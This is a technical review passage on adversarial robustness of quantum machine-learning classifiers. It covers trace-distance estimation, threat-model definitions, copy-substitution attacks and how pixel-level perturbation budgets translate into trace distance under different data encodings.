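3. Swap the two copies if the extra qubit is 1 and leave them alone if it is 0. Since the qubit is in a superposition, both happen at once.
4. Apply another Hadamard gate. The joint state is now ½|0⟩(|φ⟩|ψ⟩ + |ψ⟩|φ⟩) + ½|1⟩(|φ⟩|ψ⟩ − |ψ⟩|φ⟩).
5. Measure the extra qubit. Outcome 1 has probability ½ − ½F.

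If the states are identical, the second bracket vanishes and outcome 1 never occurs. If they are orthogonal, it occurs half the time.

Small perturbations take many runs to measure, and each run uses up one copy of each state. An infidelity of 0.01, or T = 0.1, produces outcome 1 with probability 0.005. In 20,000 runs this outcome appears about 100 times, give or take 10, which gives the infidelity to within 10 percent. Because T is the square root of the infidelity, its relative error is half as large, so T = 0.1 ± 0.005.

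Someone who has the circuit that prepares the clean state can estimate the fidelity with about half as many runs. They run the circuit backwards on the altered state and measure every qubit. The fidelity is the probability that all of them read 0, so with an infidelity of 0.01, at least one qubit reads 1 in about 1 percent of runs, instead of the difference showing up in half a percent.

These figures assume perfect gates. If gate errors cause 2 percent of runs to return a false 1, the false 1s outnumber the real ones four to one. *SupercheQ* (2022), a proposal for comparing distributed databases, describes a "destructive" version of the swap test that is easier to run because it needs gates only between matching qubits of the two copies. Its measurement destroys both copies, whereas the standard test leaves identical states undisturbed.

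When both states are mixed, the overlap F in the swap test's outcome probability becomes Tr(ρσ), as Wang and Zhang (2024) note in *Sample-Optimal Quantum Estimators for Pure-State Trace Distance and Fidelity via Samplizer*, so the test does not measure fidelity. Two copies from the faulty source have Tr(ρσ) = 0.5, so the test gives outcome 1 a quarter of the time even though the states are identical. But swap tests on ρ with σ, ρ with itself, and σ with itself together give H = Tr(ρ²) + Tr(σ²) − 2Tr(ρσ), and the bounds of Coles and colleagues then apply.

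### Tomography and trained measurements

Tomography reconstructs the whole density matrix from measurements on many copies, and a classical computer can then calculate T. It works for any state but needs a very large number of copies. For states of rank r, *Optimal lower bounds for quantum state tomography* (2025) proves that reaching a trace distance error of ε takes at least on the order of rN/ε² copies. For a ten-qubit pure state and ε = 0.01, that is about ten million copies, ignoring constant factors. Ideal swap tests reach the same accuracy in T with about 5,000 copies of each state. For a ten-qubit state of full rank, tomography needs on the order of ten billion copies.

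Variational estimation avoids reconstructing the states by searching for the best measurement. It applies an adjustable circuit to copies of ρ and σ, measures the results, and uses a classical optimiser to tune the circuit to maximise the difference in outcome probability between the two states. Since T is the maximum of this difference over all measurements, every setting of the circuit gives a lower bound on T, apart from sampling error. The method can therefore prove that an attacker exceeded a budget, but not that the attacker stayed within it, because the optimiser may have missed a better measurement.

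Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of trace distance between two arbitrary quantum states*, propose a different method based on phase estimation, a quantum routine for estimating eigenvalues. They put its running time at n²/ε⁶ for any pair of n-qubit states. That scaling cannot hold in general, because their final formula multiplies the difference between two measured values by 2^(n+4), which is about 17 million for 20 qubits. Estimating T to within 0.01 would then require measuring that difference with an error below one billionth. The numerical tests they report use single-qubit pure states, where the factor is only 32.

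### The best known algorithms

Theorists measure the difficulty of estimating T by counting either the copies of each state or the queries needed. A query is one use of a circuit that prepares a state, either forward or in reverse. A defender who generates the test inputs has these circuits, but someone who intercepts unknown states has only copies. The table lists the number of copies or queries needed to estimate T to within ε, omitting constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

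| States | Copies | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Both pure | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| One pure, the other arbitrary | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Both of rank at most r | r²/ε² | between √r/ε and r/ε² |
| Both arbitrary | N²/ε² | between √N/ε and N/ε² |

For two pure states, Qisheng Wang's *Optimal Trace Distance and Fidelity Estimations for Pure Quantum States* (2024) established how many queries are needed, and Wang and Zhang established how many copies. Their algorithm applies phase estimation to a product of two reflections, one for each state, whose eigenvalues encode the angle between the states. For trace distance, the swap test also needs only about 1/ε² copies, rather than the long-standing bound of 1/ε⁴ that they use for comparison. This is because outcome 1 becomes rarer as the states get closer, which shrinks its random fluctuations. With perfect gates, the error in T after M runs is about 0.7/√M for any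 small T. The newer algorithm's real advantage over the swap test is in estimating √F for nearly orthogonal states.

The result for the case where one state is pure is the most useful for adversarial examples, because it covers any attack on a pure input. Earlier methods needed more computation as the rank of the other state grew, which can be as large as 2^n. Liu and colleagues removed this dependence by starting phase estimation from |ψ⟩, which is close enough to the eigenvector that determines T.

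For low-rank states, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Trace Distance Estimation*, gave an algorithm with about r/ε² queries, and a version that uses about r²/ε⁵ copies. The lower limit on queries comes from *A List of Complexity Bounds for Property Testing by Quantum Sample-to-Query Lifting* (2025). In November 2026, Chen, Gao and Wang, in *Optimal Trace Distance Estimation* (2026), settled the number of copies for arbitrary states up to a constant factor:

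N² / (ε² log²N · max{1, ε² log²N}).

The method extends the swap test. Swapping two copies gives traces of products of two density matrices, and cyclically shifting k copies gives traces of products of k of them. A polynomial can approximate the absolute value function, so a weighted combination of these traces approximates the sum of absolute eigenvalues.

For 20 qubits and ε = 0.1, N²/ε² is about 10^14, and the logarithms reduce this by a factor of a few hundred. No algorithm can do much better, because the formula matches a lower bound from Wang's *A Unified Complexity Framework for Quantum Property Testing* (2026).

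### Why general mixed states are hard

Estimating T remains difficult even when the circuits that prepare the states are known. A circuit can prepare a mixed state by acting on extra qubits and then discarding them. One problem is to decide whether two such circuits output states that are close or far apart in trace distance, given a promise that one of these is true. Watrous proved in 2002 that this problem is complete for the class QSZK (quantum statistical zero knowledge), so an efficient method for it would efficiently solve every problem in the class. QSZK consists of problems where a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a quantum computer of the answer while revealing essentially nothing else. It contains every problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently alone, and as Coles and colleagues explain, researchers generally believe that it contains more. If so, no efficient quantum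 algorithm can estimate T for all mixed states.

Coles and colleagues speculated in 2019 that low-rank states might be an exception to the hardness result, and later algorithms confirmed it. The result also concerns only the worst case. For example, the noisy version of |0⟩ has full rank, but its trace distance from |0⟩ took one line to calculate.

The difficulty is that many small eigenvalues can add up to a large trace distance. The previous section's uniform distributions over 1,000 outcomes and over 500 of them are easy to tell apart only if you know which 500. Otherwise, a few samples from either distribution look alike, and only repeated outcomes begin to show that one has fewer possibilities. Trace distance measures how well the best measurement could distinguish two states, but that measurement can be hard to find.

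Among the Schatten norms, only p = 1 has this problem. Liu and colleagues note that for every p above 1, the number of copies needed to estimate the distance does not depend on the dimension or the rank. Raising small eigenvalues to a power above 1 makes them negligible, so an algorithm can ignore them. By contrast, for two images stored as files, the l_1 norm is as easy to compute as the l_2 norm.

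### Errors that spoil comparisons

Papers use different conventions for these quantities, and a number copied from one to another can change its meaning. Suppose someone reports a "distance" of 0.1 between two pure states. The trace distance depends on what the number stands for:

| What the 0.1 stands for | T |
|---|---|
| Trace distance with the factor ½ | 0.1 |
| Trace norm, without the factor ½ | 0.05 |
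| Infidelity, with squared fidelity | 0.316 |
| Infidelity, with unsquared fidelity | 0.436 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt norm | 0.071 |
| Squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm | 0.224 |

The factor of ½ between trace distance T and the trace norm is easy to overlook because the two names sound interchangeable. Liao and colleagues, for example, use trace distance in their diagram of attacks but state their limits in the trace norm. Copying one of those limits as a value of T would double the perturbation allowed to the attacker.

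Fidelity has two common definitions, one the square of the other. Wang and Zhang's 2024 paper and Liu and colleagues both use F for the unsquared version, so their formula for pure states is T² + F² = 1. A fidelity of 0.99 between pure states means T = 0.1 under the squared definition and T = 0.141 under the unsquared one. Coles and colleagues use "Hilbert–Schmidt distance" for the square of the norm.

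Reporting infidelity as if it were trace distance causes the largest relative errors for small perturbations. A pure-state attack with an infidelity of 0.0001 has a trace distance of 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. But when the perturbation mixes |0⟩ with the maximally mixed state, the two are equal, so testing only that case would not reveal the mistake.

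## Writing the attack definition: who may change what, and by how much

Let h be a quantum classifier, ρ a clean input state and ε the perturbation budget. A state σ is an adversarial example for ρ if it meets three conditions:

1. h labels ρ correctly.
2. h gives σ a different label.
3. T(ρ,σ) ≤ ε.

*Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of this form, with an l_p norm as the distance for classical inputs and trace distance for quantum states. Under its definition, a classifier has adversarial robustness of size ε if no change within ε alters the label.

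This leaves open where the attacker acts, whether σ must be a state that could occur as real data, and what happens if the change also alters the correct label. Two robustness results with the same ε can therefore concern quite different attacks. Even the third condition varies. Razavi-Far and colleagues give two ways to limit a change to a state, T ≤ ε and F ≥ 1 − ε, and the fidelity version is much looser for pure states and small ε.

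### Where the attacker acts

Liao and colleagues describe two set-ups. In the first, the classifier receives quantum states over a network, and the sender or an interceptor alters them. This attacker acts on ρ directly, so a trace-distance budget fits. In the second, the attacker changes classical data before the encoding, so the natural budget is an l_p norm, and σ must be a state that the encoding can produce.

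Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, consider a user, Alice, who knows which state she wants to classify but lacks the equipment to make it. She orders copies from Bob, who may be dishonest. Alice sets some copies aside for checking and rejects the delivery if its fidelity to the state she ordered is below 1 − χ. Bob's perturbation budget is therefore the largest change that passes Alice's check.

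In their other scenario, Alice prepares her own states and Bob supplies the circuit. The input is clean, so the trace distance between inputs is zero whatever Bob does, and the budget has to limit the difference between the intended channel and the one Bob supplies. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a related threat on shared quantum computers, where another customer's program could deliberately disturb neighbouring qubits. Trace distance is still useful when the fault occurs at a known point in the circuit. If the state just after the fault is within trace distance ε of the correct state, contraction guarantees that no label's probability changes by more than ε.

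An attacker could also leave the states alone and falsify the measurement record. *Adversarially robust quantum state learning and testing* (Aliakbarpour, Chia and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees the outcomes and then changes any fraction γ of them. For a classifier that only counts labels, this moves each label's frequency by at most γ. Reconstructing the state from the outcomes is much more vulnerable. With measurements fixed in advance and made on one copy at a time, the unavoidable error grows as γ√r for a state of rank r, while a bounded shift to every copy causes an error of only about γ. For a ten-qubit state of full rank, √r is 32, so falsifying about 3 percent of the outcomes can ruin the reconstruction, ignoring constant factors. *Shadow Tomography Against Adversaries* (2025) treats the same kind of corruption for shadow tomography, which estimates selected properties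 of a state without reconstructing all of it. The error of its protocol also has a minimum that depends on the corrupted fraction.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the circuit and its trained parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, like an employee of a cloud provider who knows the encoding but not the trained circuit. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on quantum machine learning with its own experiments, tests adversarial examples in the white-box setting. Its black-box and gray-box tests corrupt the training data, so a limit on changes to test inputs does not cover them.

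The three conditions concern only whether a suitable σ exists, not what the attacker knows. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that an adversarial example can exist even when finding it is computationally infeasible. A proof that no adversarial example exists within ε therefore protects against every attacker who stays within that budget, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attacker did not find an example.

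### Which states the attacker may use

Liao and colleagues distinguish in-distribution attacks, where σ has to encode realistic data such as an image of a digit, from unconstrained attacks, where σ can be any density matrix. Some definitions allow any pure state but no mixed states. The same classifier appears more robust when the attacker may use fewer states.

Suppose the data is a single pixel of brightness u, encoded as cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩. In the Bloch ball, these states form a semicircle from |0⟩ through |+⟩ to |1⟩, with y = 0 throughout. Let the clean input be |0⟩, a black pixel, and let the classifier measure along an axis tilted 60 degrees from the vertical towards the y-axis. The correct label then has probability 0.75. The distance to the decision boundary depends on which states count:

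| States the attacker may use | Smallest T that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|
| Any state | 0.25 |
| Pure states | 0.259 |
| Encoded pixels | 0.707 |

In this example, allowing the attacker to use mixed states barely shortens the distance to the decision boundary, but restricting the attacker to encoded pixels nearly triples it. Mixed states make more difference when the prediction is confident. If the classifier measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1, so that |0⟩ gets its label with certainty, the nearest mixed state on the boundary is at trace distance T = 0.5 from |0⟩ and the nearest pure state is at T = 0.707.

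A classifier can narrow the gap between the two kinds of attack by replacing each input with the nearest state that encodes real data. Liao and colleagues note that the smallest successful unconstrained perturbation is then at least half as large as the smallest in-distribution one. Since finding the nearest such state is impractical, they propose measuring each qubit separately on many copies, fitting pixel values to the results and classifying the state that encodes those pixels. This comes with a much weaker guarantee. For an even number n of qubits, their bound becomes

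T_unc ≥ 1 − (1 − T_in²/4)^(1/n),

where T_unc and T_in are the smallest successful perturbations of the two kinds. For ten qubits and T_in = 0.2, it guarantees only that T_unc is at least 0.001.

### What counts as success

Let c(ρ) be the true label of ρ. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions of a successful attack on classical data into three, which carry over directly to states:

- **Prediction change:** h(σ) ≠ h(ρ), so the classifier changes its answer.
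- **Corrupted instance:** h(σ) ≠ c(ρ), so the answer differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** h(σ) ≠ c(σ), so the answer differs from the true label of the altered input.

The corresponding risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input ρ has some σ within the budget that meets the condition. The three definitions agree if the classifier labels ρ correctly and small changes never alter the true label. The second assumption, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is reasonable for two images that look the same to people, if people also supply the true labels.

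Without these assumptions, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues analyse classifiers of random bit strings that answer "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 2 bits and the learned rule checks 20. By their formulas, an attacker needs to flip about 10 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 3 to reach a string the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier instead learns the two-bit rule perfectly, no attacker can cause an error, but an attacker can still change the prediction by flipping 1.25 bits on average.

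Error-region risk most closely matches what users care about, but it requires knowing the true label of every altered input. Liao and colleagues therefore use prediction-change risk. They note that an altered image may no longer correspond to a photograph of any real scene, and that an image halfway between two objects has no clear label.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines all three notions for quantum states. For a specified perturbation, each gives a score:

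- Corrupted-instance robustness accuracy is the share of altered inputs that get the original's true label.
- Prediction-change robustness is the share whose prediction stays the same.
- Error-region robustness accuracy is the share that get the altered state's own true label.

For an unknown attacker, Liu uses the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds. Liu notes that the choice of distance, such as l_1 or trace distance, affects the values and can even lead to different behaviour. The encoding from an earlier section that gives every image its own basis state is an extreme case. Under this encoding, a classifier that one brightness step can fool is very fragile in l_1, but its in-distribution robustness in trace distance is 1, the maximum, because any two different images are at trace distance T = 1.

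The scores are related. Take two classes, and let A be the accuracy on clean inputs, A* the prediction-change robustness and Ã the corrupted-instance robustness accuracy. If the perturbation changes right and wrong predictions equally often, then

Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*).

The last term counts wrong predictions that the perturbation corrects. When the perturbation changes most predictions, a more accurate classifier is less accurate under attack. With A* = 0.4, raising the accuracy from 75 to 95 percent lowers Ã from 45 to 41 percent. Liu states an equivalent formula for any number of balanced classes, but it fails for ten classes because a wrong prediction that changes usually becomes another wrong one.

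### When a small change alters the true label

Du and colleagues describe an adversarial example as having the same true label as the original, but they don't require this in their formal conditions. Liu does require it, and calls a change "relevant" if it alters the true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. On this view, a classifier should withstand irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones.

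A perturbation with a small trace distance can still change the true class of a state. Suppose a qubit's true class depends on whether its Bloch vector lies in the upper or lower half of the Bloch ball. Two states on the same vertical line, at heights 0.01 and −0.01, are only T = 0.01 apart but belong to different classes. A perfect classifier gives them different labels, which counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change definition but as correct behaviour under the error-region definition.

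Phases of matter raise the same problem. The ground state of a finite system usually varies continuously with the magnetic field, so two field strengths on opposite sides of a transition can have ground states as close in trace distance as we like.

A large robustness radius is desirable only where the true class stays the same within it. A two-class quantum classifier that gives ρ its correct label with probability 0.9 must give the same label to every state at trace distance less than 0.4 from ρ. If the real class boundary passes through that region, the classifier mislabels the states in the region that lie on the other side. Liu makes this argument about quantum models in general.

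Liu also considers an attack that swaps nearby states of opposite classes, which turns an accuracy of A into 1 − A as judged by the original labels. For equally likely states, Liu requires an overlap of at least 1 − ε to keep this attack within a budget of ε. This condition is too weak because the trace distance between pure states is T = √(1 − F), where F is their overlap, so the overlap has to be at least 1 − ε².

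A bound on the trace distance T can rule out changes to the true class when that class depends on the probability of a particular measurement outcome. If the class is "yes" whenever that probability exceeds 0.5, and the probability is 0.7 for ρ, then no perturbation with T below 0.2 can change the true class.

### Replacing some of the copies

A quantum classifier uses up many copies of its input, so an attacker does not have to alter every copy slightly. The attacker can instead replace a random fraction f of the copies with another state τ. The average state is then σ = (1 − f)ρ + fτ. Since ρ − σ = f(ρ − τ),

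T(ρ,σ) = f·T(ρ,τ).

The trace distance T(ρ,τ) is at most 1, so an attacker with a budget of ε can always replace a fraction ε of the copies of ρ with any state τ.

Liao and colleagues explain how to choose τ for a noiseless classifier. The attacker starts from an output that gives the wrong label with certainty and runs the circuit backwards, which produces an input certain to get that label. If the circuit is too large to simulate, the attacker needs a quantum computer to do this. Razavi-Far and colleagues note that most current research assumes the attacker doesn't have one.

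Suppose there are two labels and the correct one has probability p for the clean state. Replacing a fraction f of the copies reduces this probability to (1 − f)p, so the label flips when f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is about 2 percent of the copies at p = 0.51, 17 percent at p = 0.6 and 44 percent at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, the resulting trace distance is between 0.4 and 0.444, depending on τ. No attack with a trace distance below 0.4 can flip the label, so substitution needs close to the smallest trace distance possible.

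Replacing a random fraction f of the copies of a quantum state has exactly the same effect on the outcome probabilities as changing every copy to σ, because these probabilities are linear in the density matrix. Images have no direct counterpart to this. A blend (1 − f)x + fx′ of two images is at l_p distance f·‖x − x′‖ from x, but it is a single picture in which x′ is faintly visible, and a neural network's response to it need not lie between its responses to x and x′.

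This equivalence fails if the attacker coordinates the replacements. Liu and Wittek allow Bob to send identical copies, different ones, or one large entangled state. Suppose he replaces the entire batch with probability 0.05. The average state of each copy is the same as if he replaced each copy independently with that probability. Independent replacements would almost never change the label of a large batch if the classifier gives a clean copy that label with probability 0.9. Replacing the whole batch at once gives one batch in twenty the wrong label, however confident the classifier is about the clean state.

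To cover coordinated attacks, the budget has to apply to the joint state of the batch. With a joint budget of 0.05, an attack can change the probability of any final label by at most 0.05.

### What a small budget means with many copies

An l_p budget should allow only changes that a person would overlook, whereas a trace distance budget limits what any test of a single copy can detect. With M copies, that limit is weaker. If ρ and σ are pure, each batch of M copies is also in a pure state, and the fidelity between the two batches is F^M. The trace distance between them is therefore √(1 − F^M). For T = 0.1, F is 0.99. If the clean and altered batches are equally likely, this gives:

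| Copies | T between the batches | Best test is right | Checking each copy separately is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 0.309 | 65% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.796 | 90% | 82% |
| 300 | 0.975 | 99% | 98% |

Acín, Bagan and colleagues show in *Multiple copy 2-state discrimination with individual measurements* that measuring the copies one at a time, and choosing each measurement based on the previous results, works exactly as well as the best measurement on all the copies together, for any number of copies. The last column is for a simpler strategy they describe, which checks every copy against the clean state and concludes that the batch is altered if any copy fails.

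Two attacks with the same trace distance can differ in how many copies it takes to detect them. In the earlier example of noisy copies of |+⟩, where the noise in effect replaces a tenth of them with |−⟩, the best test of 22 copies is right 95 percent of the time. For two pure states at the same trace distance of 0.1, the best test of 22 copies is right only 72 percent of the time, because the fidelity between the states is higher. An attacker who wants to stay hidden is therefore better off changing every copy slightly than replacing a few.

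Real defenders usually do much worse than the best test, which requires knowing both states. The method Liu and Wittek consider for Alice requires at least 1/(Δη²) copies to estimate the fidelity to within η, with failure probability Δ. For η = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, that is 200,000 copies, whereas 300 are almost always enough for the best test at T = 0.1.

Anyone who already knows the right label can run the classifier on the whole batch to detect an attack that reliably changes the label, even if the budget per copy is small. If a thousand copies of ρ almost always get the label "plus" and a thousand copies of σ almost always get "minus", the labels distinguish the two batches. The joint trace distance between the batches must therefore be close to 1, even if T(ρ,σ) is small.

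The two kinds of budget compare as follows:

| | l_p budget on classical data | Trace distance budget on states |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The data, before encoding | The state, after preparation |
| Meaning of "small" | A person overlooks the change | A test of one copy rarely detects it |
| Effect of extra copies | None, since they are identical files | Detection becomes easier |
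| Largest possible distance | Depends on the norm, the units and the number of entries | 1 |
| Replacing a fraction f of the copies | No direct counterpart | Uses at most f of the budget |
| Does the true label stay the same? | Usually, in people's judgement | Not near a real class boundary |

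## Converting an l_p budget on classical data into trace distance

When an attacker alters classical data, the encoding alone determines how large a trace distance an l_p budget can produce. Depending on the encoding, a change of 0.05 to every pixel of an image can produce almost the maximum trace distance or leave the state unchanged.

The three standard encodings all produce pure states, so the trace distance between two encoded inputs is T = √(1 − F), where F is their squared overlap. Machine learning researchers call F the quantum kernel, and *Supervised quantum machine learning models are kernel methods* (2021) lists it for the common encodings. Substituting a kernel from that list into the equation gives the conversion formula for that encoding. The examples below use an l_∞ budget of 0.05 on pixels between 0 and 1, which is nearly 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image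 file.

### Basis encoding

Basis encoding writes the data as a string of bits and prepares the matching basis state, with one qubit per bit, so 011 becomes |011⟩. Any two different strings then have trace distance T = 1, whether they differ in one bit or in all of them.

Suppose basis encoding uses eight bits per pixel. Raising a pixel from 127 to 128 flips all eight (01111111 becomes 10000000), while raising it from 128 to 129 flips only one. Both changes give T = 1, as does replacing the image with its negative. An l_∞ budget of 1/255 or more therefore allows the maximum trace distance, while a smaller budget allows no change. The tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) calls the resulting kernel a very strict measure of similarity and arguably a poor choice for learning.

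### Angle encoding

Angle encoding, also called rotation encoding, gives each pixel its own qubit. The version that Liao and colleagues use turns brightness u into cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩, as in the single-pixel example of the previous section. If the brightness changes by δ, the overlap between the old and new qubit states is cos(πδ/2), whatever the original brightness. The overlap for the whole image is the product of these factors, so

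T = √(1 − ∏ cos²(πδ_i/2)).

Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives:

| Pixels | T |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 0.89 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.996 |

T grows this quickly because the small changes to individual qubits compound. If we test each qubit for its clean state, one altered qubit passes with probability 0.994, but all 784 pass with probability 0.994^784, less than 1 percent.

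For small changes, the l_2 norm governs the result. Since 1 − ∏(1 − s_i) is at most Σ s_i for numbers s_i between 0 and 1, and sin²(πδ_i/2) is at most (πδ_i/2)²,

T ≤ (π/2)‖δ‖₂.

The bound is nearly equal to the trace distance T when T is small. For 16 pixels each changed by 0.05, the l_2 norm is 0.2, the bound is 0.314, and the exact trace distance is 0.307. For an encoding that uses coherent states, the quantum description of laser light, the trace distance depends only on the l_2 norm, even for large changes, because the kernel is exp(−‖δ‖₂²).

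Changes with the same l_1 norm can therefore have very different trace distances. A total change of 0.8 gives T = 0.95 if it is all in one pixel, 0.31 if it is spread over 16 pixels and 0.078 if it is spread over 256. An attacker maximizes trace distance by concentrating the change under an l_1 budget and by changing every pixel under an l_∞ budget.

The trace distance also depends on how the encoding scales x into an angle. Some papers use cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩, and others use a standard rotation gate, which halves the angle. A change of 0.05 in x gives T = 0.050 with the first encoding and T = 0.025 with the second, compared with 0.078 above. Both encodings are periodic, so inputs any whole number of periods apart give the same state and T = 0, however large the l_p distance between them.

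Few experiments use angle encoding with 784 qubits. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) notes that images are commonly downsampled before encoding. Suppose average pooling reduces a 28×28 image to 4×4 by averaging blocks of 49 pixels. If no original pixel changes by more than 0.05, no average does either, and the largest possible T falls from 0.996 to 0.31. A checkerboard of +0.05 and −0.05 almost disappears, because the changes nearly cancel within each block.

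Other kinds of compression protect less. *SoK* applied angle encoding to only nine principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Changing 784 pixels by 0.05 each gives a perturbation with an l_2 norm of 1.4, and an attacker who knows the components can choose the signs so that much of the perturbation lies along them. Rescaling the components before encoding changes the conversion again.

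### Amplitude encoding

Amplitude encoding divides the data vector x by its l_2 norm and uses the resulting numbers as the entries of the state vector. Ten qubits have 1,024 entries, enough for a 784-pixel image with zeros in the unused places. The overlap between two encoded images is the cosine of the angle θ between their data vectors, so

T = sin θ.

Rescaling an image does not change the state, so a classifier that uses this encoding cannot distinguish an image from a dimmer copy of itself.

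Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*, derive a bound that is equivalent to

T ≤ ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂.

The shortest distance from x to the line through the origin and the altered image x + δ is ‖x‖₂ sin θ. The change δ joins x to a point on that line, so ‖δ‖₂ is at least ‖x‖₂ sin θ.

For a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5, alternately adding and subtracting 0.05 gives tan θ = 0.1 and T ≈ 0.10 under amplitude encoding. This holds for any even number of pixels, because ‖δ‖₂ and ‖x‖₂ grow at the same rate. Adding 0.05 to every pixel gives T = 0, because it changes only the vector's length. Under angle encoding with 784 pixels, both changes give T = 0.996.

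Dark images are easier to disturb because ‖x‖₂ is smaller. If the uniform image has brightness 0.05, the alternating change turns half the pixels black and doubles the brightness of the rest, which gives T = 0.71.

The conversion also depends on which version of amplitude encoding is used. Razavi-Far and colleagues use √(x_i/‖x‖₁) as the amplitudes, which makes the measurement probabilities proportional to brightness. For a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones, raising the black pixels by 0.05 gives T = 0.13 with the usual version and T = 0.50 with the square-root version. The second distance is larger because the square root rises steeply near zero.

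Razavi-Far and colleagues also describe amplitude encoding as especially vulnerable to changes across the whole image, and angle encoding as keeping the effects local. An altered pixel does affect only one qubit under angle encoding. But changing every pixel of the grey image moves the angle-encoded state much further in trace distance than the amplitude-encoded one, so local effects can still add up to a large total. Whether the label changes also depends on the classifier's measurement.

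### What a certificate in trace distance covers

Saxena, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes*, point out that certifying a classifier against changes to the state does not by itself guarantee robustness to changes in the data. The missing step is to find the largest trace distance that the l_p budget allows and check that it is below the certified radius.

Suppose a classifier gives an image its correct label with probability 0.9 and the only other label with probability 0.1. As shown earlier, no change with T below 0.4 can alter the label. The l_∞ budget that this covers depends on the encoding:

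| Encoding | Change allowed in every pixel |
|---|---|
| Basis | None |
| Angle, 16 pixels | 0.066 |
| Angle, 784 pixels | 0.0095 |
| Amplitude, uniform image at 0.5 | 0.2 |

The same certificate in T therefore allows only two brightness steps for the angle-encoded image with 784 pixels, but covers a budget about 20 times larger for the amplitude-encoded image.

Greater classifier confidence helps only a little. Half the gap between the two probabilities is at most 0.5, even when the classifier is certain of its answer. With 784 angle-encoded pixels, a trace distance of 0.5 corresponds to a change of 0.012 per pixel. The usual CIFAR10 budget of 8/255 allows T = 0.9997 if each of the 3,072 colour values gets its own qubit, so no certificate based on this gap can cover it.

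The classifier can still be robust. For example, if it applies no gates and measures only the first qubit of an angle-encoded image, changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 moves its outcome probabilities by at most 0.078, the trace distance for a single pixel. The certificate fails because it allows for measurements that combine evidence from every qubit. Locality-aware distances address this weakness.

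A small trace distance also limits how well the classifier can separate genuine classes, so it does not make amplitude encoding better overall. If a two-class classifier gives two images different labels with probability 0.9 each, the probability of either label differs by 0.8 between the images. This requires T ≥ 0.8, or an angle of at least 53 degrees between the data vectors. Two images with different labels but similar patterns of brightness therefore cannot both get confident, correct predictions from a single copy of the encoded state.

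Saxena and colleagues make the conversion easier by adding noise. Their method in effect adds a random Gaussian number of standard deviation σ to each input before encoding it and averages the resulting states. The smoothed states for x and x + δ are mixtures of the same encoded states with different weights, so their trace distance is at most the total variation distance between the two Gaussian distributions:

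T ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a change of l_2 norm 0.15 gives T of at most 0.12, regardless of the encoding's other details. If the circuit loads the data L times with independent noise, ‖δ‖₂ is multiplied by √L. For single-qubit rotation gates, the required noise is phase damping, which shrinks off-diagonal entries as the sign-flip channel does.

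They tested this on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. A trained linear layer reduced the 784 pixels to six numbers, which entered a three-qubit circuit. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent for σ between 0 and 1. With σ between 0.25 and 0.5, they certified almost 90 percent of 1,000 test images against pixel changes of l_2 norm 0.15. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size is 0.0054 per pixel, or between one and two brightness steps. The model's accuracy under gradient-based attacks was far above the certified accuracy, so either the certificate is loose or the attacks missed successful perturbations.

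### Most nearby states encode no image

Converting a trace distance budget into an l_p budget is harder, because most states within a given trace distance of an encoded image do not encode any image. Liao and colleagues note that the states their angle encoding can produce have measure zero among all pure states.

An angle-encoded image of ten pixels has ten adjustable parameters, while a general pure state of ten qubits has 2,046 and a general density matrix has 1,048,575. The additional states include entangled ones, which angle encoding cannot produce without further gates because it encodes each pixel in a separate qubit.

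Amplitude encoding can produce many more states, but pixel values are never negative. Reversing the sign of one entry in the state vector of a uniform 1,024-pixel image gives a state only T = 0.062 away, but that state would correspond to an image with one pixel of negative brightness. An attacker can make this change by acting on the state directly, but not by altering pixels.

Some changes to a state correspond to intuitive changes in the data. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) notes that for amplitude-encoded data, a bit flip rearranges the features and depolarising noise reduces their average contrast. If the pixels of a 32×32 image are stored row by row, flipping the first qubit swaps the top and bottom halves, which changes nothing if the image is uniform. Other kinds of noise, such as random rotations of the qubits, have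 no intuitive meaning for amplitude-encoded data.

A certificate that covers all states within a trace distance also holds for the encoded images among them, but it can understate their robustness, as it does by a factor of nearly three in the single-pixel example of the previous section.

### Training the encoding

Encodings can also be trained. *Training robust and generalizable quantum models* (Berberich, Fink and colleagues, 2024) studies circuits built from gates of the form exp[−i(w_j·x + θ_j)H_j], where H_j is a fixed matrix that sets the type of rotation. The weight vector w_j determines how strongly the rotation angle responds to the data x, and θ_j shifts the angle by a constant. Training adjusts both w_j and θ_j.

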